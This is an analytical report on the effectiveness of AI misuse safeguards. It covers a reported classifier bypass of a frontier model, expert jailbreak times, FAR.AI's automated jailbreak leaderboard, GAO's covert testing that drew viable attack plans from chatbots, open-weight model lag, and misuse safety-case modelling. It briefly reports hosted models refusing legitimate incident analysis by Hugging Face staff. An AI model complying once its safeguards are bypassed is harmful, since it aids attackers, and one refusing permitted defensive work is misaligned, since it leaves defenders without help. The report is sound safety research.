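The government has said little publicly about its technical reasons. CNAS reports that officials attributed the finding to a "highly credible trusted partner". It also says researchers at several companies besides Amazon had reportedly got past the classifiers, and that the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the problem and disable access.

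Officials had grounds for caution. Anthropic considered the model's hacking skills too dangerous to release without safeguards, and someone who has just learned of a flaw in a safeguard cannot tell how extensive it is. A suspension of a few weeks is also easier to reverse than a successful attack on a hospital or a bank.

Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and gave attackers almost nothing new. It tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also found them. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic also argued that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so a government that recalled models over them would stop nearly all new releases.

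The comparison with other models is the best evidence on either side because it is specific and other researchers could repeat it. But Anthropic ran it, and it covers only the flaws that Amazon's researchers reported. The same technique might have worked on flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such ability, but describes no attempt to develop it further. The company also called the episode routine defensive work, which seems inconsistent with its July list, where writing exploits is in the high-risk group. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic mentioned the flaws but not the exploit code.

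The lifting of the controls does not settle the dispute. Anthropic had a new classifier by then, and officials might have insisted on one whether they thought the bypass was serious or minor. Anthropic reports that government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This supports Anthropic's view, but it is Anthropic's own account of what the testers thought.

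None of these accounts links the bypass to real-world harm. On 12 June Anthropic said it had received no reports of a jailbreak that led to harm. The absence of reported harm is weak evidence of how well the classifiers work, because the public had used Fable 5 for only three days and harm can occur long after a bypass.

### The new classifier and later changes

Anthropic trained the new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report, and said that it blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. It said the model might still give information in a very small fraction of cases, but not enough detail to help an attacker. Even a small fraction matters because attackers can try again. If each try had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. But repeated attempts may attract attention,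 since Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

The 99 per cent block rate is for one known technique, and the rate for all misuse attempts could be higher or lower. The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and many users had already called the model too restrictive.

Anthropic later loosened some of its safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes how the company rewrote the rules behind its biology classifier and retrained it to allow more legitimate research, then checked that it still caught harmful requests. On 1 September Anthropic released a successor, Claude Fable 5.1, whose *System Card* (2026) reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 produced at launch, even with a wider safety margin.

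Fable 5.1 also lets any user search source code for flaws. By September, an ordinary request may therefore have produced some of what Amazon's researchers needed a bypass to get in June. A change like this could lower the count of bypasses even if the classifiers were no harder to defeat.

Anthropic's standard for reporting jailbreaks changed too. In June it said nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5. In September it said it had found no evidence of a jailbreak of "critical severity" for Fable 5.1. The September statement would still be true if somebody had found a jailbreak one step below critical, so the two statements are not directly comparable.

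### How long experts take to find a jailbreak

AISI has tested models from several developers, so its results are a useful check on any one company's claims. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of this testing, says that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested. They needed 10 minutes and an already public attack to get answers that could help with biological misuse from one leading model, but more than seven hours and a new attack for another released six months later.

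AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the difference at a 40-fold increase in expert time. This is substantial progress, but the comparison covers two models in one of the best-defended subjects. Davies (2025) leads AISI's red team, which simulates attacks on AI systems. In *State of Jailbreaks*, he describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, though he calls time "a pretty rough metric".

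More capable models are not automatically harder to jailbreak. In a public competition that AISI ran with the company Gray Swan, general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in models' resistance to attack. AISI attributes most of the improvement to the effort developers put into safeguards, which also helps explain why some companies' models are much harder to jailbreak than others'.

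The more recent figures do not clearly continue the earlier series. CNAS says that in April 2026 AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) probably describes the same test, reporting that the team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

| Model | Subject | Expert time | Result |
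|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier model of the pair, 2024–2025 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak, using a public attack |
| Model released six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours | Universal jailbreak, using a new attack |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Probably hacking | Within 6 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| Fable 5, 2026 | Not stated | Hours for single exchanges, days for long tasks | Jailbreak of unknown breadth |

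The third row does not show that safeguards stopped improving after 2025, because the subject was probably different and AISI had its automated technique by April. Davies says that whenever defenders make progress, his team develops more sophisticated attacks. The time to find a jailbreak depends on both safeguards and attacks, so it can stay the same while both improve. Judging by their titles, none of the red-team posts AISI had listed by 23 November 2026 appears to contain a newer series that would separate the effects of the two.

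The times also do not measure harm. AISI's universal jailbreaks extract answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, but a novice might be unable to use them. AISI also expects a novice would take far longer to develop such an attack.

### Why testing can miss what the public finds

After a model is released, many more people can look for jailbreaks. Suppose that testers spend 3,000 hours on a model, and that universal jailbreaks turn up at random at a constant average rate of one per 2,000 hours. The testers have a 22 per cent chance of finding none. If 10,000 members of the public then spend three hours each, their 30,000 hours should produce about 15 discoveries, though many may be the same jailbreak. Anthropic described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, so 10,000 would be a tiny share of its users.

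The calculation exaggerates the danger if most of those people are amateurs. Some people can achieve far more in an hour than others, as the tests of Fable 5 suggest. More than 1,000 hours of outside testing produced no universal jailbreak, while AISI's specialists developed a jailbreak of some kind within hours. But after a release, the extra people may include specialists who want to do harm. Anthropic said it expected motivated adversaries, such as criminals who could make money from cyberattacks, to try to get round the safeguards.

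Attackers also have more time than testers. A developer has to finish its tests by the release date, but attackers can try again whenever somebody invents a better method. The testers who failed in January 2026 could not have used the automated technique that AISI announced in February.

Sharing an attack saves other people most of the work of developing it. The 10-minute test was quick because it used an attack that was already public, whereas the seven-hour test required a new one. If somebody published that new attack, the next person might need only minutes to use it.

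Testing before release can also make a model's safeguards look weaker than they will be in use, because developers may fix the jailbreaks that testers find. The test record therefore needs to show whether testers attacked the final version.

### The race between bypass and patch

Once a model is public, its safety depends partly on how quickly the developer repairs new bypasses. Suppose that people find an average of *a* new bypasses a month, at random, and that each remains usable for *D* months. If the bypasses are independent, the share of time when attackers have at least one available is:

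exposed share = 1 − e^(−a × D)

The table shows this share for a few examples, treating a month as 30 days.

| Time until repair | One new bypass a month | Four new bypasses a month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3% | 12% |
| 7 days | 21% | 61% |
| 30 days | 63% | 98% |

Fast repairs can make up for frequent discoveries of new bypasses. Attackers have a working bypass less often when four are found each month and each is repaired in one day than when one is found each month and repaired in seven days. The hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, which retrains its safeguards every 24 hours, would be near the top of the table. Anthropic announced its repair of Amazon's technique 18 days after the government's order, although it spent part of that time reviewing the evidence with officials and other companies.

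Exposure begins when the first attacker can use a bypass, which may be long before the developer knows about it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to tell them. A company that can fix a jailbreak in a day could still leave users exposed for a month if the report went to the wrong person.

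On 30 June Anthropic announced a team to monitor the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock. It also announced a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security problems. Both should help Anthropic respond sooner when an honest researcher finds a bypass. They help less with criminals who keep their bypasses secret, because Anthropic can find them only through their use of the model.

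A repair may also be too narrow, blocking one technique but leaving a close variant that soon counts as another new bypass. Broader repairs tend to block more legitimate requests, as happened with Fable 5, and this puts pressure on the developer to loosen them later.

It is unclear whether repairing bypasses will eventually leave AI developers with few left to find, as seems to have been happening with the flaws in OpenBSD's old code. CNAS argues that it will not, because a classifier learns an approximate boundary from examples and no set of examples is complete. Anthropic also says that jailbreaks are generally harder to find and repair than ordinary software flaws. If new bypasses keep appearing at the same rate, a low incident count will last only as long as somebody keeps repairing them, so the safeguards would decay if the repair staff were moved to other work.

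Delaying attackers can still be useful. AISI uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders learn that an AI ability is coming and when attackers can use it in practice. Organisations with access to Mythos 5 can use that time to find and fix flaws in their software, which would leave attackers less to exploit if they later got past Fable 5's classifiers.

### Rating the severity of a jailbreak

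In June, officials and Anthropic had no agreed way to decide whether a bypass was serious. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, published a draft rating system for jailbreaks in November 2026. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares the draft to CVSS, the scale that security specialists use for software flaws. It covers jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and gives each one four scores from 0 to 3.

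| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing models or tools provide | The attacker gets about as much help as from a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | The jailbreak works for one action or target only | It works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer it | A novice can use it for a largely automated attack |
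| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes great expense, special access or specialised equipment | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, and the two kinds of ease measure likelihood. The final rating combines them on a scale from low to critical. Capability gain is the most important score because the rating is not meant for jailbreaks that add nothing to an attacker's existing options, however easy they are to use. Developers should still deal with a jailbreak that scores zero through their ordinary policies and security procedures. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises people not to rely on the draft before then.

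The draft closely resembles one that Anthropic published in July. Anthropic's version adds up four similar scores to reach a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the last. Assessors can raise the level if the scores understate the danger, but cannot lower it.

Under either system, Amazon's technique would score zero for capability gain if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. An official who suspected the technique could do more would reject that score, and a formula cannot settle the disagreement without further tests. A researcher who, out of caution, demonstrates a jailbreak only on harmless examples may also make it look less serious than it is. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try variants and compare the results across models. The rating would then depend less on the company whose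 product is at fault.

Ratings also depend on when they are made. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that lets a model find Log4Shell, a well-known software flaw. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021 if no other tool could have found the flaw. Today every scanner detects it, so the same jailbreak would score zero. The Forum's draft likewise compares a jailbreak with the tools attackers have at the time.

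A moving baseline is reasonable for deciding which jailbreak to fix first. It is less suitable for judging whether a safeguard remains effective, because the number of jailbreaks rated serious could fall just from attackers acquiring better tools elsewhere. To compare one year with the next, assessors would also have to rate new jailbreaks against the tools available when the safeguard was introduced.

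## When some AI models are guarded and others are not

People blocked by Claude Fable 5's classifiers can try other models, some of which are much easier to misuse. In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit AI safety research group in California, ran the same attacks on the leading models of four companies. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood all the attacks, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 could each be broken for an estimated cost of less than $300.

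### A fixed test of four models

FAR.AI's researchers chose their attacks in advance. They broke known jailbreaks down into 67 components, most of them from public sources, and wrote software that recombined them at random into 1,000 jailbreaks. An experienced tester designed another 500 from components that tend to work.

The harmful requests covered five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, the researchers first tried each jailbreak on eight requests per field and continued only if it worked on at least half of them. They tested the remaining jailbreaks on 24 new requests and then on the full set of 72. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75 per cent of the full set in any one field.

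The costs in this table are for finding one universal jailbreak by random search. The lower limit of $14,000 comes from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Universal jailbreaks among 500 designed by the expert | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
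| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The figures for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. Automated graders classified the attacks as successes or failures, and when people checked 600 of the answers, the graders had missed 24 per cent of the successful attacks but wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of the failures. But the graders did not check whether the answers were accurate, so some of the help Grok and Gemini gave may have been useless.

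The dollar amounts assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are useful for comparing models but do not show what a criminal would pay. An attacker who had to build the software would spend much more, while one who copied a working jailbreak from a friend would spend almost nothing.

The two zeros don't rule out working jailbreaks. If none of 1,000 random jailbreaks works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent. The software can produce more than 100 million combinations, so several hundred thousand of them could work. The test also left out attacks that adjust to a model's answers, which are more expensive but can be more effective against well-defended models. GPT-5.5, the predecessor of GPT-5.6 Sol, resisted the jailbreaks in the same test, although AISI had found a universal jailbreak for it within six hours in April.

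Even so, FAR.AI's method is unlikely to explain the gap between the companies. *aiXamine* (2026) tested somewhat older models with an attack that does adjust to their answers. Out of 100 points for resistance, Claude 4.5 scored 96 and GPT-5 scored 75, compared with 38 for Grok 4.1 and 20 for Gemini 3.

New versions of less guarded models do not always catch up with better guarded ones. Grok 4.5 resisted all the jailbreaks for biological weapons, ten of which had worked on Grok 4.3, but it was at least as vulnerable as Grok 4.3 in the other four fields.

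### How a guarded company's record can mislead

A company with good safeguards may see its own incidents fall while its rivals' rise. Suppose its chatbot is used for 100 frauds a month, and a new filter stops 70 of them. The fraudsters behind 40 of those 70 move to a chatbot with a weaker filter and succeed there, and the rest give up. The company records a 70 per cent fall in fraud, but victims still suffer 70 of the original 100 frauds, so the real fall is 30 per cent.

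The company's record could then improve further without any benefit to victims. If half of the fraudsters who can still get past the filter switch to the other chatbot because it is less trouble, the company's count falls from 30 to 15, but the total stays at 70.

The significance of a guarded model's good record therefore depends on how many refused users try elsewhere. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that they are unlikely to give up, and that the safety of all models depends greatly on the weakest one available, but it gives no figures on what refused users do. The argument is plausible for a terrorist group but weaker for casual offenders. Most customers who had paid the booter vDOS through PayPal did not even switch to Bitcoin, and immobilisers deterred joyriders better than professional car thieves.

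### The Government Accountability Office's covert test

A patient person can get past safeguards that block a fixed list of attacks. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the developers did not know about the tests. GAO published the results on 18 November as report GAO-27-108814, *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*.

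GAO investigators randomly assigned two AI platforms to each of two scenarios, a mass-casualty attack and an attack on the electricity grid, and tested each platform once. Every platform refused at first, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026). MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators still got usable information from each in less than 12 hours. After consulting experts, GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable, though some of the chatbots' answers contained mistakes.

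The 12 hours is an upper limit for these investigators, and GAO said the time could vary with the subject and the user's experience. GAO also agreed with Anthropic that four tests were too few to be statistically significant or to compare platforms. If attempts like these worked only half the time, all four would still succeed about one time in 16. The published findings omit the platform behind each result, so readers cannot tell from them which company had the weakest safeguards.

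It is also unclear how much the chatbots contributed, because the investigators drew on outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic questioned whether the chatbots offered any advantage over an internet search. GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said it was outside the investigation's scope.

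GAO's results are consistent with FAR.AI's. GAO tested earlier consumer models, including Claude 4 and the GPT-5 series, and its investigators had hours to work on each one. They also needed only one plan to succeed, whereas FAR.AI counted a jailbreak only if it worked on three quarters of the requests in a field. A model could therefore pass FAR.AI's test and still give a determined person the help they wanted.

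OpenAI later reran the requests behind 325 of the answers using a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. No outside organisation verified this. It was also another test with fixed requests, whereas an investigator who met a new refusal would have tried something else.

The companies' reactions suggest that incident counts can miss safeguard failures. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the conversations, and GAO could not tell whether they did so for safety or by error. Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report* notes that both platforms in the electricity scenario removed information after supplying it. The companies may have noticed more than the investigators could see. If they did not, their records for that spring could have shown almost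 no incidents even though all four safeguards had failed.

### Models that anyone can download

Users of an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, and the developer can neither watch what they do nor recall their copies. Davies estimates that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. *aiXamine* tested how well unmodified models resist jailbreak prompts, and an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-27B, scored slightly higher than Claude 4.5. Those scores do not measure how easily somebody with a copy of the model could change it.

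To prepare their test, FAR.AI's researchers used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to write harmful requests. They had three other open-weight models rate the requests because closed models often refused to do so. A criminal refused by a closed model can also switch to an open-weight one, provided that it is capable enough.

Open-weight models are catching up with closed models in hacking. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) cites AISI's July 2026 estimate that the best open-weight models perform about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months. The estimate may not apply outside hacking, and for longer hacking tasks it is based on only a handful of simulated networks.

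Some open-weight models are also cheap to use. At advertised prices, AISI estimated that one long hacking exercise would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which is also open-weight. These estimates leave out the attacker's own work and everything else a real attack requires.

#### Why the lag limits what a safeguard can do

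A safeguard on a closed model keeps a capability from people who can switch models only until an unguarded model has it too. If a lag of four to seven months applied to Fable 5, which came out in June 2026, open-weight models would match its hacking skills between October 2026 and January 2027. Catching up may take longer because those skills were exceptional. Even if nobody ever got past Fable 5's classifiers, the classifiers could not delay attackers who can switch models once open-weight models had caught up.

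The lag also reduces the value of making a safeguard stronger. Commey's model assumes that an attacker has several independent routes to a capability, each of which opens at random at a constant average rate. The rates then add:

average wait = 1 / (rate of route 1 + rate of route 2)

Suppose an attacker would need 24 months on average to find a jailbreak for a closed model and six months to obtain an open-weight model that is just as good. With both routes available, the average wait is 1 / (1/24 + 1/6) = 4.8 months. If the developer doubles the average time needed to find a jailbreak to 48 months, the average wait increases by only about 16 days, to 5.3 months.

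Developers of closed models keep releasing more capable ones, so their safeguards can always block some abilities that open-weight models don't yet have. On AISI's figures, this delays attackers' access to new hacking abilities by roughly four to seven months. The delay may be much shorter if another company hosts an equally capable model with weak safeguards. Safeguards may not delay messages that imitate banks at all, because older open-weight models can already write them.

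A closed model's incident record may not show when open-weight models have caught up with it. Attackers who can get the same help from an open-weight model have less reason to jailbreak the closed one, so recorded misuse of the closed model may stay low or fall just as its safeguards stop making much difference to those attackers.

Not all attackers can switch to an open-weight model as soon as it appears. The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 and published its weights 11 days later, but recommends at least 64 specialised AI chips to run it. A well-funded group could buy or rent these, while a teenager would probably have to wait for a smaller model or for somebody else to offer access. In Commey's model, sophisticated attackers take about a year on average (an assumed figure, not a measured one) to find a substitute for a restricted model, whereas opportunists may have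 almost no chance of finding one. A safeguard on a closed model may therefore still stop a teenager long after it has stopped delaying a well-funded group.

### Restrictions on Grok's images

A single company's safeguards can also cover only some of its products. In January 2026, after Grok's public account had posted an estimated 1.8 million or more sexualised images of women in nine days, X restricted the account, first with a paywall and about a week later with a ban on images of real people in revealing clothing. Neither restriction applied to Grok's own website and app, where the same technology remained available.

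The ban probably explains little of the fall in such images on the public account. AI Forensics' samples from 13 and 14 January, taken just before or around the time X announced the ban, already contained few people in minimal attire. The paywall may explain more, but the craze may have been fading, or X may have changed the system before announcing the ban.

The later evidence comes from a test by Reuters reporters, who found some weeks afterwards that Grok still made sexualised images on request. The test showed that Grok's safeguards did not block every attempt, but it did not measure how many other people were still trying. The reporters could have obtained the same pictures even if daily attempts had fallen from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred.

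The test and the earlier fall are therefore compatible. A paywall does not stop a determined person who can pay or use the app, but many of the people making these images had copied each other's requests in public, and some may have lost interest when making them was no longer free and easy.

### What a removable safeguard can still prevent

Commey's model provides a way to weigh this kind of partial protection. It compares two releases of the same open-weight model, one with safeguards that users can remove and one with almost none. Sophisticated attackers remove the safeguards, so they gain the same from either release and drop out of the comparison. The remaining question is whether the safeguards prevent enough opportunistic misuse to justify their costs:

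advantage of safeguards = (δm − βfd + b₁ − b₂) / ρ + I₂ − I₁

The safeguarded release is better when the result is above zero. The terms mean the following:

- **δm** is the harm that the safeguards prevent each year. Opportunists would do harm m without them, and the safeguards deter a share δ of it.
- **βfd** is the harm that honest defenders fail to prevent because the safeguards get in their way. The release gives defenders an amount of capability d, they lose a share f of it to obstacles such as mistaken refusals, and β converts lost defence into harm.
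- **b₁ − b₂** is the difference in other yearly benefits, such as privacy and competition, between the release with safeguards and the release without.
- **ρ** is the discount rate, which gives less weight to later years. Dividing a constant yearly amount by ρ gives its total present value if it continues for ever.
- **I₂ − I₁** is the difference in one-off losses that arise because nobody can recall a released model. It is positive if these losses are larger without safeguards.

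Commey's illustrative values are δ = 0.62, m = 0.62, f = 0.13, d = 1.5, b₁ = 0.34, b₂ = 0.40, ρ = 0.35, I₁ = 0.38 and I₂ = 0.52. Commey gives no value for β, so this example uses 1. The safeguards then prevent 0.38 units of harm a year but reduce defence by 0.20 and other benefits by 0.06. That leaves a net gain of 0.13 a year, or 0.37 in present value. Adding the 0.14 difference in one-off losses gives a total of 0.51, so the safeguards are worth having even though any expert can remove them.

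With these values, the safeguards would need to deter only about a third of opportunistic misuse to break even. But the values are assumptions. Commey's list of unmeasured quantities includes the number of attackers who depend on easy public access and the harm they do.

#### Changing the assumptions

The model counts all misuse that the safeguards deter as prevented. If some of the deterred users succeed with another AI model instead, the benefit shrinks. In the example, the safeguards' benefits would outweigh their costs only if no more than 46 per cent of the deterred misuse moved elsewhere.

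The result also depends on how much defenders lose. If β were 2 instead of 1, so that each unit of lost defence caused twice as much harm, the safeguards would do slightly more harm than good. Safeguards do sometimes obstruct defenders. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, its staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models. The models refused because the records contained real attack code, so the staff finished the work with GLM 5.2 on their own computers. This incident involved safeguards on hosted models and does not show how often such refusals happen. However, the same refusals in an open-weight model would slow down anyone who did not know how to remove them.

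The balance between casual and sophisticated attackers depends on the type of harm. People who would not bother to modify a model may cause a large share of the damage from sexualised images, whereas most of the danger from biological weapons may come from a few people with the skill and patience to modify one. If so, safeguards that deter 62 per cent of casual users would leave most of the biological risk in place, even if they passed Commey's test.

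Passing the test also does not mean an open release is the best choice. Commey compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. An open release with safeguards was best in 44 per cent of them, early access for selected defenders followed by open release in 31 per cent, permanently restricted access in 18 per cent and an open release with almost no safeguards in 7 per cent. These percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. With wider ranges, permanently restricted access did almost as well as an open release with safeguards.

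The most doubtful assumption in judging an early decline in misuse is that deterrence lasts forever. Once somebody publishes a modified copy without the safeguards, opportunists need no skill to avoid them. Suppose this happens after three months and everyone, including honest users, switches to the modified copy. The safeguards' benefits and drawbacks both end, and the one-off losses become the same as for a release without safeguards. In the example, the advantage falls from 0.51 to 0.03. The safeguards were still worth adding, but nobody could have told from three months of low misuse how soon the protection would end.

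## A simulated safeguard failure in a misuse safety case

A developer can simulate the loss of a safeguard. Clymer and colleagues did this for a hypothetical AI assistant whose safeguards fail overnight when someone releases a universal jailbreak. In their example, the risk of large-scale harm took three months to exceed the developer's limit. Someone counting only incidents would probably have missed the failure at first.

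The simulation is part of a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Feakins (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, traces the practice to industries such as aerospace, nuclear power and car manufacturing. A safety case starts with a broad claim and breaks it into smaller claims that people can check against test results or expert judgement. Here, the broad claim is that the assistant's expected harm stays below a threshold.

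The simplest safety case for an AI model is that it cannot do anything very dangerous. AISI expects developers of more capable models to need more complex arguments, for example about safeguards. Clymer and colleagues assume a model that, without safeguards, would give real help with large-scale harm to novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer therefore has to show that the safeguards work and that it would notice and respond in time if they stopped working. It has to argue separately that the assistant does not add to the risk in other ways, such as by helping experts.

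### From evasion time to yearly risk

In this safety case, safeguards reduce risk by wasting novices' time. To measure the time lost, the developer gives a red team harmful requests that represent what a novice would need. Each tester records how long it takes to get useful answers, and graders score each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the unguarded model's answer). The developer tells testers when it would have banned them, but adds a time penalty instead of banning them. It bases the penalty on a separate test of how long people take to get around the identity checks and open a new account.

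The results go into what Clymer and colleagues call an uplift model, which estimates how much the assistant adds to the yearly risk. The values in the last column are illustrative and do not come from their paper.

| Input | Meaning | Basis | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Number of attempts a year | Expert judgement | 12 |
| T | Time a novice invests in an attempt | Expert judgement | 6 months |
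| D | Damage from one success | Expert judgement | $100 million |
| n(t) | Chance of success after time t with no assistant | Expert judgement | 0.5% after 6 months |
| u(t) | Chance of success after time t with an unguarded assistant | Tests of the model's abilities | 1% after 1 month, 10% after 6 |
| Q | Requests a novice makes per month to an unguarded assistant | Tests of the model's abilities | 60 |
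| E(r) | Extra time needed to get r requests past the safeguards | Red team | 5 months for 60 requests |

The chance of success with a guarded assistant, g(t), follows from the last three inputs:

g(r/Q + E(r)) = u(r/Q)

A novice who makes r requests spends time r/Q on ordinary work and E(r) on evading safeguards, and has the same chance of success as a user without safeguards who makes the same requests. In the example, 60 requests take one month without safeguards and six months with them. A novice who works for six months with safeguards therefore has the same chance of success as one who works for one month without them, which is 1 per cent instead of the 10 per cent that six months without safeguards would give.

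The yearly risk with the guarded assistant is:

risk = a × D × ∫ g(t) f(t) dt

The function f(t) describes how many novices invest each amount of time, so the integral is the average chance of success across all attempts. In the example every attempt lasts six months, and the integral is 1 per cent. The expected damage is then 12 × $100 million × 0.01, or $12 million a year. Replacing g with n gives $6 million with no assistant, and replacing it with u gives $120 million with an unguarded one. The uplift is the increase in expected damage over having no assistant, so it is $6 million with safeguards and $114 million without them.

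Equation 2 in the paper appears to contain a misprint. It calculates the risk with no assistant using u, the success curve for the unguarded assistant, although the paper defines a separate curve, n, for having no assistant. Taken literally, the equation would give the guarded assistant an uplift of −$108 million a year ($12 million minus $120 million), meaning that releasing it would prevent that much damage.

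### The simulated jailbreak

Clymer and colleagues simulate novices' attempts that start at random times after the assistant's release, and combine many runs. The risk is low at first and levels off only after the assistant has been available for many months, because attempts take time. This early period of low risk would appear even if the assistant had no safeguards. In reality it might be shorter, since people already making an attempt at release could start using the assistant partway through.

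Then a universal jailbreak appears, and the assistant behaves as if it were unguarded. The risk climbs quickly and settles at a higher plateau. The risk crosses the developer's threshold three months after the jailbreak. The developer has promised to correct a dangerous deployment within one month, so in this simulation it has two months to spare. Clymer and colleagues call the one-month response time arbitrary, and the three months depend on their example settings.

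The table's figures illustrate how such a delay arises. One attempt starts each month and takes six months, so one also finishes each month. Suppose the safeguards fail completely just after a new attempt has started, and that attempts already under way gain nothing from the failure. Those six attempts finish over the next six months, each with a 1 per cent chance of success. As with working safeguards, the expected number of successes is 0.06 and the chance of seeing none is 94 per cent. No analysis of incidents during those months could reveal the failure, because none of the attempts it affects have finished.

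The first attempt to benefit from the safeguards' failure finishes in the seventh month, and the rate then rises from 0.12 to 1.2 successes a year. Even at the higher rate, there is a 53 per cent chance that six more months pass without a success. The developer therefore has about an even chance of seeing no incident for a full year after its safeguards became useless.

Clymer and colleagues assume, more realistically, that a novice whose attempt is under way at the time of the jailbreak keeps the progress made so far and continues at the unguarded pace. In their example, a novice three months into an attempt has made only as much progress as half a month of unguarded work would bring. The remaining three months count in full, so the whole attempt is equivalent to 3.5 unguarded months. If the unguarded chance of success rises in a straight line from 1 per cent after one month to 10 per cent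 after six, this attempt has a 5.5 per cent chance.

The table gives the yearly rate of successes implied by the attempt that finishes in each month.

| Months after the failure | Attempts under way gain nothing | Attempts under way speed up | They speed up, but the developer repairs the safeguards after one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the failure | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
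| 3 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.12 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.12 |

When attempts speed up, the rate rises steadily from the first month instead of jumping in the seventh. Incidents are still a poor warning, because the chance of seeing none in the first six months is 68 per cent.

How long a developer has to respond depends heavily on the threshold. With a limit of 0.6 successes a year, the rate crosses the limit in the third month, as in Clymer and colleagues' simulation. If the limit is 0.2, the rate exceeds it as soon as the first attempt finishes after the failure, and a developer that takes a month to respond is too late.

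A repair also doesn't undo the help that novices have already received. All six attempts under way when the safeguard failed had one unguarded month, so the rate stays at 0.30 until the last of them finishes. A one-month failure adds 0.09 expected successes, or $9 million of expected damage, most of it after the repair.

The code in the paper's appendix seems to double-count progress made before the jailbreak. In this example, the error would add less than one percentage point to any attempt's chance of success. If the published simulation contains the same error, correcting it would make the risk cross the threshold slightly later.

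### What happens if the assumptions are wrong

Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false but say that all can be made conservative, so that any error would overstate the risk. As they stand, some assumptions overstate the risk and others understate it.

In the example, the number of attempts is the same with or without the assistant. This probably understates the risk, since an assistant that makes a difficult crime easier may persuade more people to try it. If attempts doubled, the expected successes with working safeguards would double from 0.12 to 0.24 a year. But safeguards may discourage some people from starting, which would make the estimate too high. A developer can be cautious by assuming more attempts than it expects.

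The simulation also assumes that a jailbreak attracts no additional attempts. This understates the eventual rebound but has less effect on the delay. Suppose news of the jailbreak brings in five extra novices a month. Their attempts also take six months, so the number of successes in the first half-year doesn't change. The rate then rises to 7.2 successes a year instead of 1.2.

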